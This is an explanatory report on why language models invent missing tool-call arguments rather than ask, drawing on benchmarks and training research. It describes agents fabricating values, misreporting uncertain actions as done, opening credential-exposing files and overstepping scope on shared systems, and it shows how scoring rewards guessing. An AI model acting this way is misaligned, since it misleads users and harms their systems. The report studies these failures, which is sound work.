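# Why language models invent missing tool arguments instead of asking, and what prompting, validation and training can change

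## How a tool call is written and what goes wrong when a value is missing

Tool calling, also known as function calling, lets a large language model do things outside the conversation, such as searching a database, sending an email or setting an alarm. The model produces only text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To act, it writes a tool call, a short structured message that names a piece of software and supplies the values it needs. Prakash (2025) stresses in *Function calling using LLMs* that the model does not run anything itself. A separate program reads the call and does the work.

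People often leave out a value that the tool needs. The model can ask the user for it, or make up a plausible value and continue. Models frequently make one up, and the user may find out only from the consequences.

Models learn their behavior in two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Post-training is all the later training that turns it into an assistant or an agent. When the model is in use, it runs inside a harness, which is ordinary software that assembles the text the model reads (its context), offers it tools and runs its calls.

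### From schema to call

One request will serve as the example throughout: "Set an alarm to wake me up". It comes from Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Ask*, who give it as a typical instruction that lacks key information. Suppose the harness offers the model a single alarm tool. The developer describes that tool in a schema, a machine-readable definition of its parameters, their types, and which of them are required:

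```
{
  "name": "set_alarm",
  "description": "Set an alarm on the user's phone.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "time":  {"type": "string", "description": "24-hour clock, HH:MM"},
      "label": {"type": "string", "description": "Text to show on screen"}
    },
    "required": ["time"]
  }
}
```

A parameter is a named slot, here "time" or "label", and an argument is the value the model puts into it. The model must supply "time" but may leave out "label".

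The schema reaches the model as text. According to OpenAI's *Function calling* guide, OpenAI inserts tool definitions into the system message, the standing instructions at the head of the context, in a syntax that the model has met in training. Anthropic's *define tools* page describes much the same procedure for the Claude models. The user's request follows, and the model begins to write. If it writes a call, the harness reads it, runs the alarm software and puts the result back into the context, and the model then composes a reply to the user. For the alarm, the call might be:

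```
{"name": "set_alarm", "arguments": {"time": "07:00"}}
```

The user never mentioned seven o'clock.

### The fork before the value

The model writes this message from left to right, so by the time it reaches the value it has already passed the point where it could most easily have asked. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied that point in Qwen3-8B, a small open model, without its reasoning mode. A reply that calls a tool opens with a special marker and any other reply opens with ordinary words, so the first token determines whether the model makes a call. The researchers gave the model coding tasks with a tool available and varied only the verb. "Write" tended to produce a call and "discuss" a text answer. The average probability of opening a call was 0.85 with neutral wording and 0.004 with verbs like "discuss".

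Gong and colleagues then tested parts of the surrounding prompt separately. Without the format template, the passage that shows what a call should look like, the probability of a call fell below one in a million. With the template alone, it came close to 1, whichever verb the request contained. The instructions for calling tools thus make the model likely to call one whenever there is a task to do, and certain wordings of the request make a call less likely. The same pattern appeared in seven models from three families. They compared calling with answering, not with asking, and did not check whether the arguments were valid. It is therefore an inference, though a natural one, that "set an alarm" behaves like "write" and does not make a call less likely.

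The tendency to call a tool can also be detected inside the model before it writes the call. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026), a simple linear classifier predicted from a model's internal activity whether it was about to call a tool. The correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.4 or more across broad regions of nearly every model, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

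Once the model opens a call to set an alarm, it writes the tool's name, the parameter's name and a quotation mark, and the likely continuations are then clock times. A question to the user would be unusual there, and the harness would pass it to the alarm software as if it were a time. The model ranks the candidates by how well they fit the preceding text, and seven in the morning fits a request about waking up. Nothing in the resulting string marks it as a guess. The probability of an invented time is the probability that the model opens a call multiplied by the probability that it then fills the slot with a made-up time. If the second probability is close to 1, how often the model invents a time depends almost entirely on how often it opens a call.

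Strict schemas increase the second factor. OpenAI's *structured outputs* guide says that under a strict schema the model returns a value for every parameter. It also warns that the model can hallucinate when the input is unrelated to the schema, because it still tries to fit it. Constrained decoding, the technique used to enforce the schema, blocks any token that would break it. To let the model mark a value as "not given", a developer has to allow an explicit null value.

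Developers can also remove the model's choice between asking and acting, or move it. Anthropic explains that when a developer forces a tool call, its interface supplies the opening of the reply, and the model then produces no ordinary text before the call, even if the prompt requests some. The model therefore cannot ask a question first. Prakash's shopping assistant instead has a tool named "clarify_request", whose only parameter is a question for the user, so the model chooses between asking and acting when it writes the tool's name.

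Models differ in whether they ask or guess. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* guide describes a user who asks "What's the weather?" when the weather tool requires a location. Claude Opus, the larger model, is much more likely to notice the gap and ask. Claude Sonnet might ask, especially if the prompt tells it to think before it writes a call, but it might also fill in "New York, NY". Wang and colleagues blame the tendency to guess on the next-token objective of pre-training, while Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), in *When2Call*, suspect the data used in later training.

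### Four origins of the same value

An invented value is an argument that neither the user, nor the context, nor an earlier tool result supplies or supports. The definition turns on where the value comes from. Whether the value happens to be right is a separate matter, and the call alone does not reveal the origin, since the same "07:00" can arise in quite different circumstances:

| What the model has to go on | What "07:00" then is |
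|---|---|
| Earlier in the conversation the user wrote "I'm getting up at seven all week" | A value taken from context |
| The schema's description of "time" includes "use 07:00 if the user gives no time" | A documented default |
| The calendar tool returned a meeting at 08:30, and the user's past alarms rang ninety minutes before such meetings | A reasonable inference |
| Nothing in the request, the history or any tool result bears on when this user wakes | An invented value |

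The line between inference and invention is not sharp, because a value can have more or less evidence behind it. Many people get up at about seven, which is some evidence for choosing that time, but it would lead to the same choice for a night nurse. Under the definition, a value based only on what people generally do is invented. So is "New York, NY", although Anthropic's guide describes Sonnet as inferring "a reasonable value".

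Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) made similar distinctions for automatic argument checking in *Judges Follow the Reference*. They sorted values by the text they match: something visible in the dialogue, something further back in the history, the same thing in another format, a default in the schema, or nothing at all. On FinTrace, a set of financial queries, 45% of the values with no matching text were correct, compared with 97.5% of those visible in the dialogue. These percentages depend on how the benchmark's builders made the wrong calls, but a value with no matching text is not necessarily wrong, because a sound inference also leaves no matching text.

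A value taken from a source can still be wrong. *SAP* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) says that arguments in long tasks should come from the initial state of the environment, the results of earlier calls, or earlier user messages. It lists stale values as a failure alongside fabricated ones. For example, if the user wanted a 06:00 alarm yesterday because of a flight, a model that copies 06:00 today has taken the value from context but may still wake the user an hour early.

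### Errors that software can catch

Several other faults are also called hallucination but need different fixes. A model may invent a tool, which Ross and colleagues count whenever a model prefers a tool call even though the prompt offered no tools. It may invent a parameter, such as "snooze_minutes" for a tool that doesn't have one, or choose a value outside a fixed list. It may also write a malformed call, with a bracket missing or a number where the schema requires text.

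A program that compares the call with the schema can detect all of these errors. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* page recommends strict mode to prevent parameters that do not exist, and a shorter list of options to prevent values outside the list. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) groups invalid parameter names with broken syntax, and puts values with no grounding in the context in a separate error category with wrong dates and swapped identities.

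Wrong values also appear to be more common than other argument errors. In *Agent Seer* (2026), a system that generates test scenarios from tool specifications, an inaccurate value was the worst argument error in 223 records, compared with a bad format in 35, a wrong type in 31 and a wrong name in 11. Some inaccurate values may be ones the user supplied and the model misread, so the count doesn't measure how often models invent values.

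### Why an invented value goes unnoticed

*Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes interface validity from execution validity. A call has interface validity if its arguments fit the schema, and execution validity if it can run, for example because the file it names exists. An alarm time of "25:00" would fail one of these tests, depending on how much the schema specifies. "07:00" passes both even if it is the wrong time, because no step compares it with what the user wanted, which nobody recorded. The alarm software returns a success message, the model reports that the alarm is set, and the user finds out about the error only after oversleeping.

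Agents are also worse at noticing faults when the tool reports no error. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) planted faults in tool results across 1,920 trials with six models. Agents treated a fault as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a well-formed wrong value. In 26.8% of trials they reported problems that did not exist, so part of the 58.8% may be false alarms. The comparison with an invented alarm time is an analogy, because these faults were in the tools' results and an invented time is in the call itself. If anything, an invented time gives less sign of a fault, since the tool does exactly what the call specified.

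An obvious safeguard is to have a second model review the call, but Ma and colleagues found a weakness in this approach. They measured how often such judges scored a correct value above a wrong one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. When the text given to the judges included the source of the correct value, four judges scored between 92% and nearly 100%. When the text no longer included that source but still contained a wrong value, their scores fell to between 40% and 49%. The judges tended to accept whatever value appeared in the text.

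This matters for invented values because they soon become part of that text. Once the model has written "07:00", the string stays in the history, and a later call, perhaps to start the coffee machine, can copy it. In a further test by Ma and colleagues, three of the four judges gave higher scores to wrong values that had appeared earlier in the history than to those that had not.

### When asking is worth it

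Asking about every gap would be tiresome, and some guesses are good enough. Let p be the chance that the model's best guess is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost to the user of a question. Acting at once carries an expected loss of (1 − p) × L. Asking, if the answer is reliable, removes that loss and costs c. So the model should ask if

(1 − p) × L > c

This is a special case of a rule that *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies to language agents. The agent estimates how well it would do if it acted now and how well it would do on average after hearing the answer to a question. It asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

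The expected loss from guessing can differ greatly between calls. Suppose, for illustration, that 07:00 has a 0.4 chance of being the right alarm time, that the user loses 60 minutes if it is wrong, and that reading and answering a question takes half a minute. The expected loss from guessing is 0.6 × 60 = 36 minutes, far more than the half minute a question takes, so the model should ask. Now suppose a weather tool has a parameter for the temperature unit, the model's guess has a 0.95 chance of being right, and a wrong unit means 0.2 minutes of mental conversion. The expected loss is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 minutes, well below half a minute, so the model should pick a unit.

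The rule is equivalent to asking when p is below 1 − c/L. For the alarm, that threshold is about 0.99. For the temperature unit, asking is worse than the worst mistake, so it is never justified, however uncertain the model is. A single confidence threshold cannot suit both cases. Dong and colleagues found the same limitation in tests with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, where their rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In a guessing game that mixed low stakes (animals) with high stakes (medical diagnoses), their rule scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best confidence threshold.

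L can also be zero, or close to it, as with the alarm's label. In *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a benchmark for agents that advise people, a solver computes how much each missing fact could change the best decision, and a fact that would not change it is not worth asking about.

Answers are sometimes wrong as well. *CAPTURE* (2026) proves a theorem for a choice between two options that adds the answer's error rate to the cost of asking. If we extend this to a loss of L, the condition for asking becomes (1 − p) × L > c + e × L, where e is the chance of a wrong answer. If the sleepy user names the wrong time once in fifty, the right-hand side for the alarm rises from 0.5 to 1.7, still far below the 36 on the left.

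These quantities are hard to estimate in practice. A single value of L treats a ten-minute error the same as a three-hour one, and L is smaller if the model states the time in its reply, because the user can then correct it before going to bed. Estimating p is harder, because in Dong and colleagues' method the estimate comes from the model itself. If the model doesn't detect that the time is missing, it in effect sets p to 1. The left-hand side is then zero, so the model won't ask, however large L is.

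## How often agents ask in 2026: the AM-Bench experiment

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents ask, across 20 combinations of model and harness. Agents here are models that work through a task in many tool calls.

### One task in seven versions

The researchers adapted 48 tasks from two collections, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harness-Bench. The tasks include scheduling a meeting, filtering bank transactions and repairing a broken network connection. Each task has a complete version and six versions in which some information is ambiguous or missing. That information concerns the goal (what to produce), the context (which files, people or systems to use) or the constraints (what the agent must leave alone).

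In one task, the agent has to produce a sales report. The complete request identifies the authoritative source, shows the format of the result and names the tool that submits it. The ambiguous-context version refers only to "available task sources". The missing-context version omits the guidance on sources and the instructions for submitting the report.

Two DeepSeek V4 models, two GPT-5.6 models and GLM-5.3 each ran under four harnesses: Codex, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw. Every version ran three times in each of the 20 combinations of model and harness, for a total of 48 × 7 × 20 × 3 = 20,160 runs, each limited to five minutes.

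A run counted as completed if the agent produced the required output and took the required steps. It counted as successful if the agent also respected every constraint in the complete version. The same standard applied to all seven versions, so agents sometimes had to meet requirements that nobody had told them about.

| Version of the task | Completed | Successful | Agent asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|
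| Complete | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Missing context is the case most like a request to set an alarm without giving a time. Success fell from 76.5% to 19.4%, and agents asked questions in fewer than one run in six. Some of their questions were exactly the right ones. In the bank task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol under Codex asked which company's transactions to find, where to write the output and what format to use.

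More often, the agents searched for the missing context themselves. They used an average of 166,000 tokens per run, compared with 107,000 for the complete version. In the logs for one combination, GLM-5.3 under Codex, 98 of the 141 runs with missing context broke no rule but left the task unfinished. Only 13 of those 98 stopped to ask a question. An agent that doesn't ask may therefore leave the task unfinished instead of inventing a value, and the success rate does not distinguish between these failures.

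### Why every run with missing constraints failed

The seemingly alarming result in the last row of the table needs careful interpretation. In the meeting task, the agent has to find three time slots and draft an invitation. The complete request forbids the agent to open protected profiles or "validation packets", and the tool descriptions warn that the packets expose credentials. The missing-constraint version removes the prohibition and the warnings, and also tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful".

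An agent that then opens the packet has followed its instructions but broken a rule it never saw. Across the 48 tasks, agents finished 77.5% of these runs, slightly more than with complete information, and every finished run broke at least one unstated rule. Because the agents never saw those rules, the zero is weak evidence that they are reckless, but it does show that leaving out a rule does little to stop agents from going ahead. A schema at least lists "time" as required, so an agent can tell that the value is missing, but nothing in the context shows that a prohibition is missing.

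The ambiguous version is a fairer test, because the request still included a warning against secret material. Even so, agents asked in only 5.8% of runs, and they broke a constraint in more than half of the runs they completed.

### The same model under different harnesses

Agents asked in about 14% of runs, averaged over the six incomplete versions. The rate was 26.6% under NullClaw, 10.7% under Codex, 9.5% under NanoBot and 8.5% under OpenClaw. Across models, it ranged from 6.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 18.2% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The standard deviation was 7.4 percentage points across harnesses and 3.9 across models.

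Almost all of the spread across harnesses comes from NullClaw. When Huang and colleagues left it out, the standard deviation fell to 0.9 points across harnesses and 2.7 across models, whereas with NullClaw included it was larger across harnesses. The experiment therefore shows that a harness can greatly change how often a particular model asks, but not that harnesses generally matter more than models. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs under NullClaw and 3.0% under OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked less often under NullClaw (10.5%) than under OpenClaw (19.4%).

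Whether an agent asks depends on the harness as well as the model, so DeepSeek V4 Pro's failure to ask under OpenClaw cannot be blamed on the model alone. Moving every model to NullClaw would not solve the problem, since GPT-5.6 Luna asked in only 10.0% of runs there. Some of the extra questions under NullClaw were also unnecessary, because agents asked more often on complete tasks too, at a rate 6.3 points above the average for the other harnesses. The harnesses differ in their prompts, tools and memory, and the experiment did not vary these separately, so the cause of the difference in asking rates is unknown.

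*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places more emphasis on the model. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, covers 69 kinds of software and server maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches of a code repository, with 32 wordings of each request. Under one harness, OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% of runs, Codex-5.1-mini in 10.5% and DeepSeek-V4 in 1.7%. The researchers call the tendency to ask "primarily a model property".

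The harness still made a difference. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs under OpenAI's own Codex harness, three times as often as under OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a dry run without asking the user anything. Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex harness makes asking a visible option, but they did not test this. In AM-Bench, where Codex ran non-interactively, agents did not ask more often under it.

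AM-Bench's requests varied three things separately: how clearly they stated the action, how clearly they identified the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. An unclear target hurt performance the most. Among runs in which the agent acted, the share of safe and correct actions fell from 67.9% with a fully named target to 8.6% with the vaguest description. Agents asked more often as the target became less clear, presumably because a question like "which branch?" is easy to formulate.

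The agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would reach a shared or production system, almost as if L, the loss from a wrong guess, were the same in both cases. When they acted, they hit a wrong target or exceeded the intended scope in 55.8% to 67.8% of cases, depending on the combination. That is 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs.

### What a tool for asking changes

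In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from existing tasks to make 285 incomplete variants. They gave agents a tool called "ask_user", with a second model playing the user. On MCP-Atlas, a set of tasks that agents solve by calling outside services, the share of runs in which the agent asked a question ranged from 50% for Gemini 3 Flash to 97% for GPT-5.2.

These rates are far above those in AM-Bench, though the tasks and models differ as well. Agents that have the tool don't always ask. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of code repairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used it in 11% of runs, compared with 73% on MCP-Atlas, and Gemini 3 Flash never used it. Part of the drop may be sensible. Pu and colleagues classed 35 of the 100 SWE-Bench Pro variants as harmless, because agents reliably worked out what was missing, compared with 20 of the 100 MCP-Atlas variants. That difference is too small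 to explain the whole drop.

Answers helped a good deal. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47% of the incomplete MCP-Atlas tasks in at least one of three attempts without the tool and 78% with it. It had solved all of the complete versions. GPT-5.2 gained about as much but asked more questions.

One sentence in the prompt also affected how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked questions. It asked 266 in 300 runs when told that the user was sitting beside it, waiting to answer, and 124 when told that the user was very busy and that it should make reasonable assumptions about minor details. The gain in partial progress on the tasks fell from 25.6 to 16.7 points, so some of the questions it didn't ask would have been useful.

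### Estimating the value of an answer in AM-Bench

Nobody answered the agents in AM-Bench. A run that stopped with a sensible question therefore usually counted as incomplete, and the observed success rates are hard on agents that ask. Huang and colleagues estimated what answers would have been worth by replacing the result of each run that contained a question:

estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

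Here C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if not, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if not, and F is the same agent's average success on the complete version of the task. Average success rises from 12.5% to 36.6% for missing goals, from 19.4% to 29.1% for missing context, and from zero to 3.2% for missing constraints.

The method assumes that any question, even a narrow one, gets the agent all the missing information, and that the agent then performs as well as if it had had that information from the start. It also ignores rules the agent broke before asking. The estimates are therefore probably too high, yet they are still small because agents rarely asked. When context was missing, agents asked in only 16.5% of the failures that complete information could have fixed.

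The tasks also test more than missing arguments. An agent can fail because it skipped a required step, read the wrong source or ran out of time. In one run on an access-log task, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a report that passed the output checks, but it failed the task because it had left out a required call that lists the tools. Huang and colleagues did not count how often agents invented values, so the 19.4% does not show that agents made something up in the other 80.6% of runs.

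### Asking about the right things

Agents did get answers in the planning tasks of *From Questions to Decisions*. This benchmark, also called Ask2Decide, has 43 tasks, such as routing vans or assigning nurses. A simulated operator knows facts missing from the request and the records, for example that one van must be back by 10:00. The researchers told the agents to ask before planning because their first plan would count.

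With facts missing, the first plan was impossible to carry out on 58% of tasks for GPT-6.1 Sol, 79% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 81% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 98% for GLM-5.3 Flash. When the same models received every fact at the start, the rates were between 5% and 28%, so they could solve most of the problems when they had the facts. GLM-5.3 Flash asked 0.6 questions per task, which explains its high failure rate, but GPT-6.1 Sol asked 8.2 and still failed on more than half of the tasks.

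The models often asked about facts that did not matter. The researchers had paired facts that change the best plan with look-alikes that do not, such as the return time of a different van. Before its first plan, GPT-6.1 Sol learned 52% of the facts that mattered and 41% of the look-alikes, compared with 39% and 32% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 43% and 38% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On 17 of the larger problems, GPT-6.1 Sol no longer favored the important facts. It asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the important facts and 39% of the look-alikes, so asking more often would not have been enough.

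The operator answered only questions about specific objects, so "any other constraints?" yielded nothing, although a helpful colleague would probably have answered it. The hidden facts are also only loosely comparable to a missing argument, because about half of them changed a number already in the records. In those cases the agent had an outdated value, whereas in the alarm tool example the value is missing. Each model ran each task only once, and the researchers describe the work as ongoing.

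In AM-Bench, 19 people also played the operator on 22 of the tasks. After a wrong plan, 43% of the human replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated operator. Many people said only that the plan was wrong. Experiments in which a model plays the user, including LHAW, may therefore overstate how much an agent learns from a reply.

### Questions in everyday use

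Benchmarks contain far more gaps than ordinary work does. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyzed millions of interactions with the company's models, some of them in Claude Code, its coding agent. According to the software company Cosmic, the study found that on the most complex goals, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%. The comparison draws on 500,000 interactive sessions, according to a figure caption reproduced by MarketNews.

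Most of these stops had little to do with missing values. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents*, a summary of the same research, lists offering a choice between approaches as the most common reason (35%), followed by gathering diagnostic information (21%) and clarifying vague requests (13%). If that 13% also holds for the most complex goals, Claude stopped over a vague request in about 2% of turns on those goals.

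We can't tell from the figures whether that is too few. Nobody knows in how many of the other turns Claude guessed at missing information, and a count of questions and interruptions would miss any invented value that the user didn't notice. These sessions also had a person available to answer questions, unlike when an agent runs unattended.

### When a guess was good enough

*AgentAbstain* (2026) cites two earlier benchmarks that also found low rates of asking. Agents in NoisyToolBench tended to fabricate missing arguments. The ten models in ClarifyMT-Bench asked too rarely, especially as conversations grew longer.

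Treviño, Contant and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models*, measured how often models notice missing information and how often their final answers pass despite it. Their benchmark, FAIL-TALMS, includes 599 requests from which they removed a value that a tool needs, such as the city in a question about the weather. When asked whether each request contained enough information, six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, recognized the gap in only 2% to 42% of cases, yet their final answers passed in 14% to 40%.

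In 13% to 33% of cases, a model declared the information sufficient and then passed. Treviño and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how "the stock" is doing today without naming one. A model may assume the S&P 500, the most widely followed index of American shares, and be right. The scoring probably also helped models pass, because GPT-4o graded the answers from the request, the tool results and the final response, and could accept a plausible guess even if a real user had meant something else.

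When the researchers let the models ask a person questions, the pass rate rose from 36% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 31% to 61% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o asked the person in 58% of cases, although it recognized that information was missing in only 21% when asked directly. A model's own report of whether it has enough information is evidently a poor guide to whether it will ask when it can.

Without that help, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 42% of the gaps and GPT-4o detected 18%. GPT-4o still had the higher pass rate, so a developer choosing between them on pass rate alone would have picked the model that detected fewer gaps.

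## Where the guessing comes from: pre-training, later training and scoring

Pre-training partly explains why language models invent values. *Learning to Ask*, by Wang and colleagues, gives the common explanation that a model learns to predict the next token, so it fills any gap with whatever usually comes next. This accounts for how a model can produce a plausible wake-up time such as "07:00" and why that time may be wrong, but it does much less to explain why the model guesses instead of asking. There is better evidence that this comes from later causes, above all the way developers score and reward models.

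### Why fitting text produces errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain precisely how pre-training leads to false statements. They connect generating statements with the simpler task of judging whether a plausible statement is valid. Their proof uses the language model itself to make that judgment.

Suppose every plausible statement is either valid or an error, and the training text contains only valid ones. Half of the statements put to the judge come from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked at random. The judge accepts a statement if the language model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

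generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model generates statements above the threshold and how often such statements occur in the training distribution.

The proof considers the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. Each error that the judge wrongly accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of all errors that it accepts is at most the probability that the model generates one of those accepted errors. For valid text that the judge wrongly rejects, the proof uses calibration: a calibrated model puts as much total probability below the threshold as the real text does. At most |V|/|E| of the model's probability there can go to valid statements, because there are |V| of them with at most 1/|E| each, so the rest must go to errors. Adding the two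 cases gives the bound, with a factor of 2 because valid statements and errors each make up half of the test.

For example, each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern connects names with dates. If the training text doesn't help, the judge does little better than chance, so its misclassification rate is close to one half and the bound on false statements is close to 1.

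To estimate how many facts are out of reach in this way, Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Alan Turing: the share of a sample made up of things seen exactly once estimates the chance that the next draw will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem lowers this bound by δ and two correction terms, 2/|E| and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. For birthdays and a billion examples, the correction terms are each about half a percentage point, so a perfectly calibrated model (δ = 0) would still get at least about 19% wrong.

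Kalai and colleagues trace these errors to fitting a model to the distribution of text, by whatever method, and say explicitly that the errors don't depend on predicting one token at a time. The common explanation is therefore right to place the source in pre-training but wrong to blame next-token prediction. Kalai and colleagues also reject the idea that such errors are inevitable in a finished system, since a program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never makes one.

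### From facts to missing arguments

The theorem concerns facts, and Kalai and colleagues do not extend it to missing arguments. Their definition excludes a closely related case, in which a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about cellphones, because the error depends on something outside the prompt. The limits are even clearer in the earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, from which this work grew. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, a fact in that framework is a statement that the distribution of documents can produce, which rules out "This user wants to get up at six tomorrow."

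The user's wake-up time is like a birthday that never appeared in the training text, so a model that relies on general habits will often get it wrong. The comparison is limited because the missing alarm time is evident from the schema and the request, whereas nothing in a question about a birthday shows whether the model has learned the answer.

Pre-training doesn't rule out asking, either. In the theorem, "I don't know" is a valid response that occurs in the training text at some rate, and a well-fitted model reproduces that rate. People often reply to a vague request with a question, and a model that imitated them well would do the same. How often it would ask depends on the training text, and the theorem doesn't specify a rate.

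### Why a guess scores better than a question

Kalai and colleagues' account of why errors survive post-training applies more easily to tool calls. Most tests award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know" or a request for clarification. A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores better on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks the researchers examined grade this way. Developers who choose and tune their models by such results will favor models that guess.

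The researchers propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. "I don't know" still scores 0. The expected score of an answer is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The model should answer if its expected score from answering is above 0, that is, if p > (1 − p) × t/(1 − t). Multiplying both sides by (1 − t) gives p − pt > t − pt, and adding pt to both sides gives p > t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points for 0.9. Ordinary grading corresponds to a threshold of 0.

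This is the same rule as the one for when asking is worthwhile, under which the model should ask if p is below 1 − c/L. Abstaining forfeits the point that a correct answer would have earned, so c = 1. A correct answer scores L = 1 + t/(1 − t) = 1/(1 − t) points more than a wrong one, so 1 − c/L = t. The alarm's threshold was just above 0.99, so a test that reflected the user's interests would deduct 119 points for a wrong time. AM-Bench deducted no points for one and usually gave no credit for a sensible question.

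The argument establishes an incentive to guess, but not how strongly training responds to it. As one piece of evidence, Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training and less so after reinforcement learning. In a talk with the same title as the paper, co-author Vempala (2025) argued that post-training makes matters worse by penalizing "I don't know" as heavily as an error.

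### What happens when only correct answers earn a reward

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested such scoring as a training signal. They used reinforcement learning to train four small open models, two only pre-trained and two already tuned to follow instructions, on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 1 point and anything else earned 0.

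They then gave the models unanswerable problems, many of them unanswerable because a necessary fact was missing, and told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. On one set of these problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% before the training and 8% after it. The other three models declined 1% or fewer after the training.

The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 85% of the same test set, and two other models declined about 80%. The smallest model stayed at 4%, and learned to decline reliably only when unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training. Accuracy on solvable problems mostly fell by five points or less, although three models lost 7 to 10 points on a set of only 40 competition questions.

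The algorithm and nine-tenths of the data were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from what the reward covered. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to guess if declining is never rewarded, but it does not inevitably do so. An agent trained only on complete requests is in a similar position, because asking the user a question never helps it finish the task.

The models rarely declined before this training, so the reward strengthened an existing tendency. Declining is also easier than asking, because the model doesn't have to work out what to ask for. Some of the improvement may come from refusing more often whether or not a question has an answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on unanswerable factual questions rose from 9% to 99%, but Shi and colleagues did not report how often it refused answerable ones.

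### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Many developers now use reinforcement learning to make models reason at length before they answer. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) examined how this affects tool use, though they tested missing tools rather than missing arguments. They wrote requests that each required one of 296 tools, then gave the model either no tools or only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. A second model judged whether the response made up a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

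The main comparison was between two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on tool-use tasks. One was trained to call tools directly, and the other to write out its reasoning first.

| Version of the model | Hallucinated with no tool | Hallucinated with an irrelevant tool | Reward on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
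| Trained to reason first | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase in hallucinations is most closely associated with the reasoning step. Both versions had the same data, reward function and settings, but the version that reasoned gained 0.23 in reward and the other only 0.06. The extra hallucinations could therefore come from reasoning, or from training that pushed the model further towards completing tool tasks. Comparing the versions at equal reward would help to distinguish between these explanations.

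In another experiment, the researchers trained the same starting model on grade-school mathematics without tools, and it still hallucinated tools more often as training went on. Overfitting to tool-use examples therefore can't be the whole explanation. The tool-trained model also hadn't simply stopped following instructions, since its score on a standard instruction-following test fell only from 62.4 to 59.8.

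Some models let the user switch reasoning on or off, so its effect during use can be measured separately. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B misbehaved in 56.8% of cases with an irrelevant tool, compared with 36.2% with reasoning off. With no tool available, the rates were 5.4% and 4.1%, a difference of about four requests out of 296. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the rates were about four percentage points higher with reasoning on in both situations.

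Other evidence, however, suggests that reasoning can help. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that GPT-5 has significantly fewer hallucinations, especially when reasoning. Claude Sonnet is also more likely to ask for missing information when prompted to think first, according to Anthropic's guide. Reasoning can help a model notice that information is missing, but it can also lead the model to justify a guess. The outcome probably depends on which behavior was rewarded in training.

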